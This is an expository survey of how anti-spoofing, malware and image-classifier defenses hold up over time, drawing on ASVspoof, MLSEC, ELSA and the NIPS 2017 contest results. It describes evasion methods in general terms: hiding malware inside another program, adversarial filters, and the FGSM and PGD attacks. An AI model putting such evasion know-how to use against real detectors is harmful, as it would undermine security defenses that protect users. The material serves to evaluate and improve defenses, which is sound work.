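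The challenge had a closed condition, which allowed only the official training data, and an open condition, which also allowed outside data and models pretrained on large collections of speech. *ASVspoof 5* (2024), the organizers' first summary of the results, lists a best EER of 8.61% in the closed condition and 2.59% in the open one. The two baseline systems had EERs of 29.12% and 36.04%.

### Why the headline scores are not comparable

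The lowest equal error rate (EER) under closed rules rose from 0.22% in 2019 to 8.61% in 2024. Attacks may have improved, but the recordings, the compression and the rules for making the test data also changed. Nautsch and colleagues faced the same problem in 2019 and judged progress by how far entries beat the baselines instead of comparing scores with those of earlier editions.

The main measure has changed twice. The tandem cost introduced in 2019 counts the errors of the fake-speech detector and the speaker verification system together. Even a perfect detector would have scored 0.0627 that year on synthetic and converted speech, because the speaker verification system made mistakes of its own. The winner scored 0.0692. ASVspoof 5 scores the detector alone, with

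detection cost = β × P(miss) + P(false alarm).

P(miss) is the share of genuine clips that the detector rejects, and P(false alarm) is the share of fakes that it accepts. The organizers assumed that 5% of clips are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine clip, so β = (1/10) × (0.95/0.05) = 1.9. The official ranking uses the threshold that minimizes the cost. Finding that threshold requires knowing which clips are fake.

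The minimum cost and the EER both assume an ideal threshold, but a bank has to set its threshold in advance. The organizers also calculated the cost at a fixed threshold, −ln 1.9 or about −0.64, which suits scores expressed as log-likelihood ratios. The winner of the open condition had a minimum cost of 0.075 but a cost of 1.00 at the fixed threshold. Its scores all lay between 0 and 1, so it would have accepted every fake. A simple transformation of the scores largely solved this problem. If new attacks or recording conditions shift a detector's scores, it may fail in use while its EER stays the same.

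Older editions also contained the kind of accidental clues that the backward check can expose. For one of the ASVspoof 5 attacks, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the level of a clip's loudest point separated the original fakes from genuine clips almost perfectly. Silence at the start or end of a clip can also reveal fakes. The organizers removed such clues from the development and evaluation sets but left them in the training set, to encourage methods that don't depend on them.

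Other researchers now test on versions of the 2021 data with the silent parts removed, which *Enhancing Multi-Corpus Training in SSL-Based Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) reports are harder than the standard versions. If a detector relied partly on silence in 2019, its score that year was inflated, which would explain part of the rise in its error on ASVspoof 5.

Such an effect can be large, as in the 2019 replay contest. On the computer-simulated replays used for the ranking, the best entry had an EER of 0.39%, against 11.04% for the better baseline. On a small set of real replays, which did not count toward the ranking, the best entry's EER was 30.74% and the baseline's was 12.73%. The best entry went from 10.7 points better than the baseline to 18 points worse, a retained gain of about −1.7, although no time had passed. Nautsch and colleagues suspect that noise in the real recordings caused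 the reversal.

### Earlier leading designs on ASVspoof 5

The two baselines in ASVspoof 5, RawNet2 and AASIST, are neural networks that work directly on the sound wave. Both had performed well on earlier editions. The organizers retrained them on the new training set, so their equal error rates of 36.04% and 29.12% measure how well the methods carried over. A copy of AASIST trained only on the 2019 data might have done better or worse.

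AASIST's EER was 17.8% on the development set, where the attacks were also new to it but the audio was uncompressed. It rose to 25.3% on the uncompressed part of the evaluation set and 29.1% on the full evaluation set. Compression accounts for roughly 4 of the 11 points between the two sets. Much of the rest probably comes from harder attacks, including three with filters built to mislead AASIST. The development score was already poor, and the organizers attribute the baselines' weakness to both the home recordings and the more advanced attacks. They did not rerun the simple baselines of 2019, so a retained gain can't be calculated from these results.

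Other entries show that the AASIST design was still useful and that an outdated training recipe explains a good part of the baseline's failure. One team averaged four AASIST networks trained on artificially distorted copies of the data and got an EER of 14.75% under the same closed rules, about half the baseline's. In the open condition, another team attached AASIST to a large pretrained speech model and reached 4.04%.

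### The newest detectors on older attacks

Improvement on the latest edition did not carry over to the earlier ones. For a second paper with the main title *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) asked the five best teams in the open condition to use the systems they had entered to score clips from other datasets. The teams in second to fifth place agreed. Each test contained about 3,000 genuine clips and 3,000 fakes. The table gives the four systems' EERs in percent.

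| Test data | 2nd place | 3rd place | 4th place | 5th place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 2015 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| 2019, synthetic and converted | 16.3 | 17.3 | 16.7 | 26.6 |
| 2021, over phone lines | 15.7 | 18.7 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| 2021, compressed | 11.6 | 10.6 | 14.9 | 14.2 |
| In-the-Wild | 14.7 | 13.4 | 10.2 | 6.9 |

All four systems fail the backward check. Their error is at least twice as high on every earlier edition as on their own, and often four or five times as high. Newer attacks can't be the reason, because the fakes from 2015 and 2019 were made with older technology. The error also doesn't grow steadily with the age of the data, since all four systems did better on the 2015 clips than on those from 2019. Sending the 2019 fakes over phone lines made little difference to most of the systems.

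The In-the-Wild dataset contains genuine and fake speech of politicians and celebrities, collected from the internet. The fifth-placed system was the worst of the four on the 2019 data but the best on In-the-Wild, so even the ranking of the systems depends on the test data.

The contest's rules may have encouraged entrants to fit their detectors closely to ASVspoof 5. In the first phase, they could submit scores up to four times a day and see results on part of the evaluation set. They had only one submission in the final phase, but by then they had learned which changes helped against the attacks in the test. Defenders in the real world rarely get such quick and accurate feedback on attacks they have never seen.

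### One detector, three training sets

The four systems differed in their designs and training data, so their results can't isolate the effect of old training data. Wang and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison by training a single design on the 2015, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 training sets, separately and in combination. The design combines the pretrained speech model wav2vec 2.0 with a small classifier. They tested each version on 14 collections, and the table shows some of the EERs in percent.

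| Test data | Trained on 2015 | Trained on 2019 | Trained on ASVspoof 5 | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 11.7 | 6.4 | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| 2021, over phone lines | 17.6 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 7.3 |
| 2021, compressed | 9.1 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| ASVspoof 5 | 19.6 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| In-the-Wild | 12.3 | 10.7 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| DFADD | 21.0 | 15.9 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 14 | 20.3 | 17.0 | 11.7 | 11.7 |

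On the ASVspoof 5 test, training data from 2019 did almost as well as ASVspoof 5's own training data, which includes five years of new attacks. The EERs were 10.9% and 10.6%. The 2019 set has 25,380 clips, according to *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), and the ASVspoof 5 set is about seven times as large, with about 182,000.

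Training on data from 2015 gave a much worse EER of 19.6%. This may be because the 2015 fakes predate the neural speech generators that appeared in the 2019 edition. If so, training data stays useful while attackers keep using the same broad kind of technology, and loses much of its value in one step when they change it. Three training sets are too few to establish this pattern, and they differ in size and choice of attacks.

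Guessing has an EER of 50%, so the up-to-date detector's advantage over guessing on ASVspoof 5 is 50 − 10.55, or 39.45 percentage points. The detector with 2019 data keeps (50 − 10.86) / 39.45, or 99%, of that advantage, and the one with 2015 data keeps 77%. By this measure the half-life is longer than nine years. However, guessing is a very weak baseline, and the 2015 data almost doubled the error rate, which would matter to a user such as a bank.

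Five-year-old training data does worse on the other collections than on the official test. On In-the-Wild, the detector trained on 2019 data made four times as many errors as the one trained on ASVspoof 5 data. On DFADD, a collection of fakes from recent generators based on diffusion and related methods, it made about eleven times as many. The ASVspoof 5 training set includes diffusion-based fakes, which helps explain its advantage on DFADD. Its more varied recordings may matter more on In-the-Wild.

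Old training data can still be worth keeping. Training on the 2015 and ASVspoof 5 data together gave the lowest average error over the 14 tests, 11.0%, but raised the error on ASVspoof 5 itself from 10.6% to 12.2%. Adding the 2019 data instead of the 2015 data lowered the ASVspoof 5 error from 10.6% to 9.1%.

Trained only on ASVspoof 5, this detector had an EER of 10.6% on that edition and 8.1% on the 2019 test. The four leading contest systems had EERs of about 3% to 4% on ASVspoof 5, but 16% to 27% on a sample of the 2019 data. The extra work that earned them their places apparently made them more accurate on ASVspoof 5 but less accurate on older attacks. The tests used different samples, so the exact size of this trade-off is uncertain.

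### The return of an old attack

The hardest attack in the closed condition of ASVspoof 5 used MaryTTS, a speech synthesizer based on an old method called unit selection. It cuts recordings of the victim into short pieces and joins the ones that match the sounds of a new sentence. MaryTTS had already appeared in the 2015 and 2019 editions.

The baseline detectors AASIST and RawNet2 had EERs of 60.0% and 63.8% on this attack. An EER above 50% means that a detector tends to rate fakes as more genuine than real speech. An even cruder unit-selection program in the development set chose at random when several pieces fitted and skipped any sound it had no piece for. Both baselines had an EER of about 79% on its output.

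These fakes sound unconvincing. Wang and colleagues (2025) heard joins when listening casually. They also ran a program that predicts how natural a clip would sound to listeners. Its ratings alone separated the crude fakes from genuine speech with an EER below 2%, compared with 13% for MaryTTS and 56% for YourTTS, a publicly available neural generator. Adding a measure of sound quality to a detector might therefore stop the old attacks, but it would not help against good modern ones.

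The training data probably explain this. All eight attacks in the ASVspoof 5 training set use neural text-to-speech and produce the final sound wave with a version of the same network, HiFi-GAN. A detector can do well on such data by learning the traces that kind of network leaves. MaryTTS leaves no such traces because each piece of its output comes from a real recording of the victim. Entrants under the closed rules couldn't train on older ASVspoof data, which contain MaryTTS fakes. Similarly, SpamAssassin 3.3.0 caught none of one kind of old spam, though version 3.2.0 had caught some of it.

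In the open condition, MaryTTS was among the easiest attacks to detect, and YourTTS was the hardest. Pretrained models may have helped because they learn in detail how natural speech flows, which could make the joins stand out. Some entrants may also have trained on outside data that included unit selection. The published results don't show how much each factor contributed. MaryTTS became easy to detect again although the attack itself had not changed, so its success under the closed rules reflected a gap in the defenders' training more than an advance by attackers.

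### What pretrained speech models changed

Models such as wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM learn general features of speech from large collections of unlabeled recordings. Entrants in the open condition attached a classifier to such a model and trained the two together to recognize fakes. Their best EER was 2.59%, compared with 8.61% in the closed condition.

Comparing each team's results across the two conditions is more informative, because the same people faced the same attacks. Eleven named teams entered both conditions. Nine of them used a pretrained model in the open condition, where their EERs were about 2 to 8 times lower. One team's EER fell from 26.2% to 3.4%. The other two teams had the same EER in both conditions, presumably because they submitted the same system twice. The nine teams may have changed other parts of their systems too, but they all improved, which suggests that pretraining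 was the main cause.

Pretrained models also narrowed the gap between adversarial attacks and ordinary ones. However, the attack builders had aimed their detector-fooling filters at an AASIST network without pretraining, and the gap might have been wider if they had targeted a pretrained detector. All four systems in the backward check used pretrained models, yet they had EERs of more than 10% on every earlier edition.

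Pretraining also makes fair testing harder, because a model may have learned from the recordings used in the test. For ASVspoof 5, the organizers excluded every evaluation speaker who also appears in LibriSpeech, a popular source of pretraining data, and prohibited models trained on a larger collection that overlapped with the evaluation set. Wang and colleagues (2026) note that such overlap is becoming harder to avoid.

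Detectors could also become less reliable without any action by attackers. Neural audio compression rebuilds a recording with a network much like those in speech generators, so it can leave traces in a genuine clip like those in fake speech. In ASVspoof 5, this type of compression was the most difficult for detectors. If telephone services adopt it widely, a detector that looks for such traces will start to reject genuine callers.

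### Attack builders who never met the entrants

Experts in speech synthesis built the attacks in ASVspoof 5, and they were not trying to beat the entrants. But the organizers let the builders of the development and evaluation attacks test their fakes on surrogate detectors, which stand in for the defenses that an attacker can't access. A builder could upload up to 500 fakes per round, see the surrogates' error rates, and adjust the generator. In earlier editions, the organizers checked only that the fakes could fool a speaker verification system.

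Few builders made much use of this opportunity. Wang and colleagues (2025) call the use of surrogates "modest" and show results for three attacks that builders strengthened over several rounds. For two of these, the builders chose the version that best fooled speaker verification. Only the third group chose its version by how well it fooled the fake-speech detectors. Its attack was still the easiest in the development set for RawNet2 to detect and the second easiest for AASIST, with EERs of 15.2% and 4.8%.

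The adversarial filters were a more direct threat. On fakes from a modern generator, one filter tuned against AASIST raised AASIST's EER from 16.4% to 50.0%, no better than guessing. It also raised RawNet2's EER from 22.6% to 57.6%, although the builders had not tuned it against RawNet2. The same method backfired on the crude unit-selection fakes, where AASIST's EER fell from 78.9% to 33.7%, though the two figures come from different sets of clips. These filters are the closest the series has come to adaptive attacks, but they were still static for the entrants, because the builders finished them without seeing any entries.

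An ASVspoof score therefore mostly measures how well a detector handles unfamiliar attacks, which are not always harder to detect. Nautsch and colleagues sorted the 2019 attacks by how much they had in common with the training attacks. The five best entries detected wholly unknown attacks about as well as known ones. The worst results were on a voice conversion system that shared a component with a training attack. Four of the five entries had tandem costs between 0.78 and 0.88 on it, compared with 0.42 for a perfect detector.

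*Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a 2026 contest, the ImageCLEF Deepfake Task, in which some teams generated fake speech and others tried to detect it. Each generation team produced 480 clips in the voices of 16 people. A team's score was the quality of its clips multiplied by their success in evading detectors, including those of other participants. Unlike the ASVspoof rules, this scoring gives attackers a reason to care about the entrants' detectors. But the detection teams didn't know in advance which generators they would face, and a single edition can't show how either side responds to the other's results.

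### Newer speech generators

Speech generation has advanced since the organizers assembled ASVspoof 5. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that well-known benchmarks, including ASVspoof 2021 and a collection of fakes that circulated in 2024, contain no speech from the generators released in 2024 and 2025. Most detection research also uses neutral, read speech, while newer generators can produce laughs, sighs and whispers.

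*VoxENES 2026* (2026) tested eight existing detectors, without retraining, on a bilingual set of fakes from recent text-to-speech and voice conversion systems. The best had an EER of 28.98%, and many of the others did about as badly as guessing or worse. The new generators only partly explain these error rates, because the test clips had also gone through realistic processing and the detectors were sensitive to it.

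Detectors had similar trouble with older collections that they had not trained on, so the 29% EER on VoxENES may not be a sign of rapid aging. In a controlled comparison by Wang and colleagues (2026), the detector trained on 2019 data had an EER of 33.9% on one part of a 2022 Chinese challenge and about 25% on both rounds of its 2023 successor. Even with ASVspoof 5 training data, its EERs on the same tests were 24%, 14% and 19%. The VoxENES result is within or close to the range of these EERs, although the older collections predate the generators in VoxENES.

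A new detector can also fail on older fakes. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) presents a system with an EER of 0.16% for detecting fakes on SpoofCeleb, the source of its training data. Its combined cost for detecting fakes and verifying speakers was 0.04 on SpoofCeleb but 0.40 on ASVspoof 5. The ASVspoof 5 attacks are older than the system, so they can't have made it obsolete.

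Unseen methods of generating speech remain the hardest problem in the field, according to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, a review from November 2026. An unseen method can be hard to detect even if its output doesn't sound good, as MaryTTS was two years earlier. To find out how much of the error on new generators comes from detectors aging, researchers would need to put old and new fakes through the same processing, test the same detectors on both, and then retrain the detectors on some of the new fakes.

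## Malware detectors in a three-year evasion contest

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC), which held a malware contest each year from 2019 to 2021, let attackers submit a file, see whether the contest's detectors flagged it, and revise it. The builders of the ASVspoof attacks could not test and revise their attacks against the entrants' detectors in this way.

All attackers started with the same 50 working Windows malware samples. They had to alter each sample until the detectors classified it as legitimate software, without changing what it did when run. The organizers checked each sample's behavior in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does. An attacker earned one point for each detector that each altered sample evaded, so a contest with three detectors had a maximum score of 150.

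The detectors classified each file without running it. From 2020 on, contestants could enter their own detectors. *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) reports that an entry had to flag less than 1% of legitimate files, miss less than 10% of malware, and return a result within five seconds. The limit on false alarms ruled out detectors that simply flagged every file.

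### The three malware contests

In 2019 the organizers supplied all three detectors. *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning* (Ceschin and Botacin, 2021) describes two neural networks that read a file's raw bytes and one classifier that uses extracted features, such as the software libraries a program calls. Contestants had full copies of the detectors and could test files on their own computers as often as they liked. Microsoft (2020), a sponsor of the next edition, reported that several researchers bypassed all three detectors completely and that dozens more achieved high scores.

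In 2020 the organizers kept the feature-based classifier as a baseline and invited contestants to submit defenses. Attackers could see only the submitted detectors' outputs, not their code. About 60 people registered, but CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) counts only two valid defenses and five people who got working malware past at least one detector. Erwin Quiring and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig built the winning defense, PEberus. Their account, *Against All Odds* (2020), reports that 23% of validated samples (altered files that still worked) evaded PEberus, compared with 58% for the runner-up and 94% for the baseline.

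SECRET (2020), the Brazilian research group behind the runner-up, lists 65, 165 and 270 evasions for the same three detectors. These counts match the percentages if there were 286 validated samples. SECRET also won the attack track by getting all 50 samples past all three detectors, so it made at least 50 of the 65 evasions of PEberus, and other teams made at most 15.

The team needed 741 queries, about five per point. The attack track opened on August 6 and the team reached the maximum score on September 6, so the two new defenses lasted at most a month before one attacker had beaten them on every sample. The team spent less than a month on the attack, since it took a break in the middle for other academic duties.

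The altered files also evaded some commercial products they weren't designed to evade. CUJO AI ran the first ten samples through VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. On average, 79% of the programs detected the original malware, 62% detected the winner's versions, and 53% detected versions made with a generic transformation that wasn't aimed at any particular detector. As with the language model attacks in *AutoDojo*, a generic method can work better than a tailored one against targets the tailored one wasn't designed for.

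Contestants submitted all six defenses in the 2021 edition. Attackers evaded the best three 162, 193 and 231 times and the others 714, 734 and 1,840 times. The winning attackers, again from SECRET, scored 196 out of 300. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* notes that this was the first year without a perfect score against the malware detectors. The top contestants got 25 to 32 of the 50 samples past all six.

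### Why the editions are hard to compare

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenses | 3 from the organizers | 1 from the organizers, 2 from contestants | 6 from contestants |
| Attackers' access | Full copies | Answers only, except for the baseline | Answers only |
| Maximum file size | 5 MB | 2 MB | 2 MB |
| Best attack score | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 | 196 of 300 |
| Best attacker's queries | Not limited or scored | 741 | 600 |

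The best attacker's score fell from 100% of the maximum to 65%. Better detectors and stricter rules may both have contributed, and the scores alone can't separate their effects. In both earlier editions, SECRET had beaten the detectors with the most successful attack, which hid the malware inside another program that released it later. Mosquera, who came second in both tracks in 2021, reports in *amsqr at MLSEC-2021* that the rules that year banned this attack, though they still allowed related methods that worked only in memory, and made contestants wait an hour between sandbox submissions.

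The number of evasions is no better as a measure, because the 2021 figures include repeated successes with variants of the same malware and so grow with the number and persistence of the attackers. CUJO AI reports that the top defenses failed on less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions. This rate isn't comparable to PEberus's 23% in 2020, which counts only files that worked. Dividing PEberus's 65 evasions by all 5,654 checks in 2020 gives about 1.1%. The 2021 rate is also low largely because one contestant made 55,701 queries and scored only 114 points. If that person had given up early, the same detectors would have had a much higher failure rate.

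Even query counts are hard to compare. CUJO AI describes the 2021 winners' 600 queries as one query for every two evasions, while Ceschin and Botacin calculate about three queries per evasion. Both figures are correct if testing one file on six detectors counts as six queries. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the 741 queries of 2020 were counted the same way.

With so few entrants, each result also depends heavily on who took part. SECRET attacked its own detector in 2020, with the advantage of knowing how it worked, and CUJO AI does not think it is a coincidence that the top two attackers of 2021 were also the top two defenders. The six defenses of 2021 were also not independent of each other. Mosquera practiced on detectors trained on two public malware collections, reasoning that few other large collections exist, so the unknown defenses had probably been trained on the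 same data.

In 2020, a bug in the last five days of the contest made the system accept every altered file as working, even if it crashed. As a result, the organizers at first named the wrong contestant as the winning attacker. They noticed the mistake only when they read that contestant's solution.

### One detector against old and new attacks

Before the 2020 MLSEC contest, SECRET tested its detector on 594 evasive files from 2019, all variants of that year's 50 original samples. The detector caught 88.91% of them, or 528 files, although it had not seen them in training. A few weeks later, 58% of the validated samples in the 2020 contest evaded it. The pre-contest test is the closest substitute for running every defense against every edition's attacks, which no MLSEC organizer did.

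The detector's retained gain depends on which attackers one counts. If the baseline missed all the 2019 files, the detector's advantage over it was 89 percentage points on the old attacks and 36 on the new ones, which would be a retained gain of about 0.4. But the detector and the baseline both missed all 50 of SECRET's own altered files, so the retained gain on those was zero.

Both tests used the same detector and almost no time passed between them, so neither figure measures aging. The 2019 files were static attacks aimed at other models. In 2020 the attackers could query the detector and adjust. The difference between 89% and 42% detection therefore mostly shows how much a test with old attacks can overstate the strength of a new defense, as Carlini and colleagues warned for image classifiers.

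The team's later results cast doubt even on the first number. In their 2021 slides, Ceschin and Botacin tested three versions of their detector on evasive files from 2019 and 2020, and the 2020 version caught 0.31%. All three percentages match whole numbers of files if the test set contained 644 files, which is the 594 from 2019 plus 50 from 2020. If the detector had caught 528 of the 2019 files and none of the 2020 files, it would have scored 82%.

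A different threshold may explain part of the contradiction. In the 2020 contest, the detector treated a file as malware unless it was at least 80% confident that the file was legitimate. The usual cutoff is 50%, which flags fewer files. The slides discuss the choice of threshold only after this comparison, so the later test may have used the usual cutoff. But the team also reports that moving from the usual cutoff to 80% reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.1%. Flagging more files can't reduce false alarms on the same data. The two detection rates can't be reconciled without the threshold and file list for each test.

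Retraining did not make the detector usable again. Ceschin and colleagues added the 594 old evasive files to its training data, and the new version caught all 50 of the team's 2020 attacks. But it also flagged 78.54% of clean Windows programs, up from 0.1%. The method itself failed, because the altered malware resembled legitimate software so closely in the features the detector used that it could not learn to catch one without flagging the other.

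Changing the features helped more. For 2021, the team dropped features based on counts of certain text strings, used more information about a file's structure, and encoded it differently. In the slides' comparison, these changes raised the detection rate on the old attacks from 0.31% to 27.48%. The redesigned detector won that year's defense track.

The team had already seen a detector fail for reasons unrelated to time or evasion. Its earlier research model, trained on malware collected in Brazil, performed well on Brazilian samples but badly on the contest's more international ones. A model trained on the international collection did badly on the Brazilian samples. If the team had compared only its Brazilian results with the later contest results, it might have mistaken a regional difference for aging.

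### What layered defenses added

PEberus first ran checks to address the "semantic gap" between what a detector reads in a file and what the program does when it runs. Several different classifiers then evaluated the file, and a stateful component used earlier queries to detect attackers who kept submitting variations of a file.

These layers delayed SECRET's attack in 2020 but did not stop it. The team first padded the malware with material that made it look more like legitimate software, a method that had worked in 2019. This got 36 of the 50 samples past the baseline, 8 past the team's own detector and none past PEberus. The team then hid the malware inside another program, which got all 50 past the baseline. By the time it had adapted this method to beat its own detector too, 21 samples had also evaded PEberus. The team guessed that PEberus was detecting traces of the hidden malware,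 disguised those traces, and got the remaining samples through.

Once the attackers had hidden the malware and disguised its traces, several layers failed because they all examined the outside of the file. Ceschin and colleagues suggest that a detector could extract and decode the hidden contents before judging them, but doubt it could do so within the contest's five-second limit. Real antivirus products also have to work quickly, so the limit is realistic, but it favors this kind of attack.

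The stateful layer had few submissions to compare. Mosquera's 2021 version stores fingerprints of files the detector has already identified as malware and compares new files with them. This can stop an attacker who submits one small change after another. SECRET did most of its testing on its own copies of earlier models and in its own sandbox, so it submitted few files. The rules also encouraged contestants to make fewer queries by using the number of queries to break ties, and CUJO AI noticed that contestants submitted more slowly than in 2019.

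Defenses with several components also did well in 2021, but SECRET's winning entry used one classifier with better-chosen features. Mosquera's entry, which borrowed several of PEberus's checks, came second with 193 evasions. Applebaum's *kipple*, which combined three classifiers with a stateful check, came third. Applebaum reduced its false alarms partly by including a fixed list of known legitimate files, which does not help with software that isn't on the list.

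*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) measured more directly how combining detectors affects the detection of Android malware. A neural network hardened by adversarial training still caught 31% of the malware when an automated attack could change up to 25 features of each app. Averaging its scores with those of an ordinary network reduced this to 21%. Running the two in sequence, so that either could flag an app, increased it to 40%. An attacker can lower the average by fooling only the weaker network, but has to fool both when they run in sequence.

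Part of the improvement came with more false alarms. The sequence flagged 1.7% of legitimate apps, compared with 1.1% for the hardened network alone and 0.5% for the averaged pair. Against a stronger attack that allowed up to 100 changes, the sequence caught 10.6% of the malware, barely more than the 10% caught by the hardened network alone. As with PEberus, the extra layers helped most against attackers who stopped early.

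### Aging without a targeted attack

Most detectors never face a month of deliberate attack by people who can query them, but they still lose accuracy because malware authors change their programs to avoid detection in general and legitimate software changes too. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes drift in this field as at least partly intertwined with evasion. Some drift has causes other than evasion. The paper mentions APIGraph, a tool that groups system functions with similar purposes so that a detector is less affected when developers replace one with another.

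Researchers long overlooked this decline because they trained and tested detectors on apps from the same period. Pendlebury (2021), in *Machine Learning for Security in Hostile Environments*, found that biased experiments had inflated the results of leading detectors. *TESSERACT*, which Pendlebury co-wrote, avoids this bias by training detectors only on older apps and keeping the share of malware realistic in its month-by-month tests. In the 2024 version of the study, the detection rates and F1 scores of two Android detectors fell at first, then recovered modestly after month 28. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A half-life calculation assumes a steady decline, so its forecast for these detectors would have been misleading.

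The size of the decline varies widely between datasets, so a detector's lifetime on one is a poor guide to its lifetime on another. *LAMDA* is a collection of Android apps from 2013 to 2025 for studying long-term drift. Detectors trained on its earliest apps scored 97.4% on other apps from the same period, 59.4% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.2% on later apps. In a similar test on an older dataset, the score fell from 85.9% to 66.7% and then stayed about level, at 68.2% in the most distant period.

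ELSA, a European research network on safe AI, organized a contest for Android malware detectors for a security conference in April 2025. The organizers, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, wanted to address two weaknesses: detectors lose accuracy quickly as apps change, and attackers can evade them with small alterations. Contestants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. One track tested the detectors on apps from 2020 to mid-2022 and summarized their F1 scores as an Area Under Time. Another used an automated attack that could query each detector without limit and change up to 100 of an app's features.

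The table shows the percentage of malware that some of the detectors caught before and after the automated attack. The last column gives each detector's Area Under Time without an attack, where 1 is perfect.

| Detector | No changes | Up to 25 changes | Up to 100 changes | Area Under Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.79 |
| DeepTrust | 78.3 | 43.3 | 19.9 | 0.78 |
| SecSVM | 75.4 | 15.0 | 5.4 | 0.77 |
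| SVM-CB | 75.4 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 0.76 |
| C-PCT | 59.6 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.62 |

DREBIN, a simple linear classifier from 2014, had the best score on the time track, but it led DeepTrust by only 0.011, and *TESSERACT* treats differences below 0.02 as insignificant. The organizers had retrained DREBIN on newer apps, so its success shows that the method had lasted for more than a decade, not that an old detector had. A small number of changes chosen to fool it immediately made it almost useless. SVM-CB was designed to hold up better over time by limiting the influence of features that had proved unstable, but it did slightly worse on the time track than plain DREBIN.

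Good performance over time is therefore weak evidence of resistance to a targeted attack. DeepTrust did well on both, but its result against the attack may be too favorable. The organizers had published the attack code, and Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues tuned DeepTrust against the same kind of attack. They also attribute its strength partly to its switching between networks, which makes it hard for a step-by-step search to follow. Athalye and colleagues defeated a similar defense in image classifiers, scrambled gradients, by redesigning the attack, but nobody in the 2025 contest was assigned to do this for DeepTrust.

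The time track may also make detectors look more durable than they are. According to ELSA, the organizers labeled an app as malware if at least 10 of the antivirus programs on VirusTotal flagged it, and as legitimate if none did. They left out apps that one to nine programs flagged, to avoid false alarms and borderline software. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes new malware that most antivirus programs did not yet detect. Malware that evaded all of them counted as legitimate, so a detector that caught it would have lost points.

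## Image classifiers and the attacks that followed each defense

Researchers who study image classifiers often try to break each other's published defenses, and may eventually publish an attack that succeeds. This informal contest has no schedule, so its record shows when somebody decided to attack a defense, not how the defense performed at regular intervals.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input, here an image, that an attacker has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In well-known demonstrations, classifiers labeled a panda as a gibbon and a cat as guacamole. Most studies let the attacker change each color value by at most a fixed amount, ε. Color values run from 0 to 255, so an ε of 8 allows changes of up to about 3% of the range, which people rarely notice.

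The fast gradient sign method is a simple attack that takes a single step:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient).

The attack moves every color value up or down by the full ε, whichever increases the classifier's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original.

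A white-box attacker has a full copy of the classifier and can calculate the gradient directly. A black-box attacker doesn't have one, but can build adversarial examples against a similar model and try them on the target. The share of these examples that also fool the target ranges from a few percent to almost all.

Researchers mostly test defenses on three collections of images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny color pictures of ten kinds of things, such as trucks and airplanes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand categories). They measure a defense by its robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

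### The NIPS 2017 contest

In 2017, Google Brain organized a formal contest for NIPS, a machine learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes three optional practice rounds, on August 1, September 1 and September 15, and a final deadline of October 1. Teams submitted 107 defenses and 156 attacks as programs. The organizers used the attacks to alter 5,000 secret photographs, with ε from 4 to 16, and ran the defenses on the results. Attackers could neither inspect the defenses nor query them.

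The table gives the percent accuracy of some of the defenses, both averaged over all attacks and against the attack that lowered each defense's accuracy most.

| Place | Team | Average | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4 | 25.2 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5 | 26.7 |
| 4 | erko | 91.2 | 29.2 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1 | 6.8 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2 | 53.6 |
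| 56 | Organizers' best baseline | 77.3 | 1.9 |

The average includes many weak attacks, but a real attacker would look for the strongest one. By that standard, the best defense was in 24th place, and the first-place defense mislabeled 88% of the images from one attack.

The winning team, mainly from Tsinghua University, trained a neural network to remove an attacker's changes from an image before classification. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), it trained this denoiser on 14 kinds of attack and averaged the outputs of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser.

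Within about four months of the deadline, *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) reduced the denoiser's accuracy from 75% to 0% with an ε of only 2. It also attacked a method by the runner-up team that randomly resizes and pads each image, reducing its accuracy from 36% to less than 1%. In April 2018, *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) broke the denoiser again by applying ordinary PGD to the whole system, denoiser included. This attack could make the classifier give any chosen label, with a 100% success rate. The denoiser's designers had not yet presented it at the conference that accepted their paper.

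These attacks are consistent with the contest results, because the attackers had full copies of the defenses. Uesato and colleagues still count the denoiser as progress against black-box attacks. The new attacks also targeted the version the team released with its paper, not the contest entry, which averaged four classifiers.

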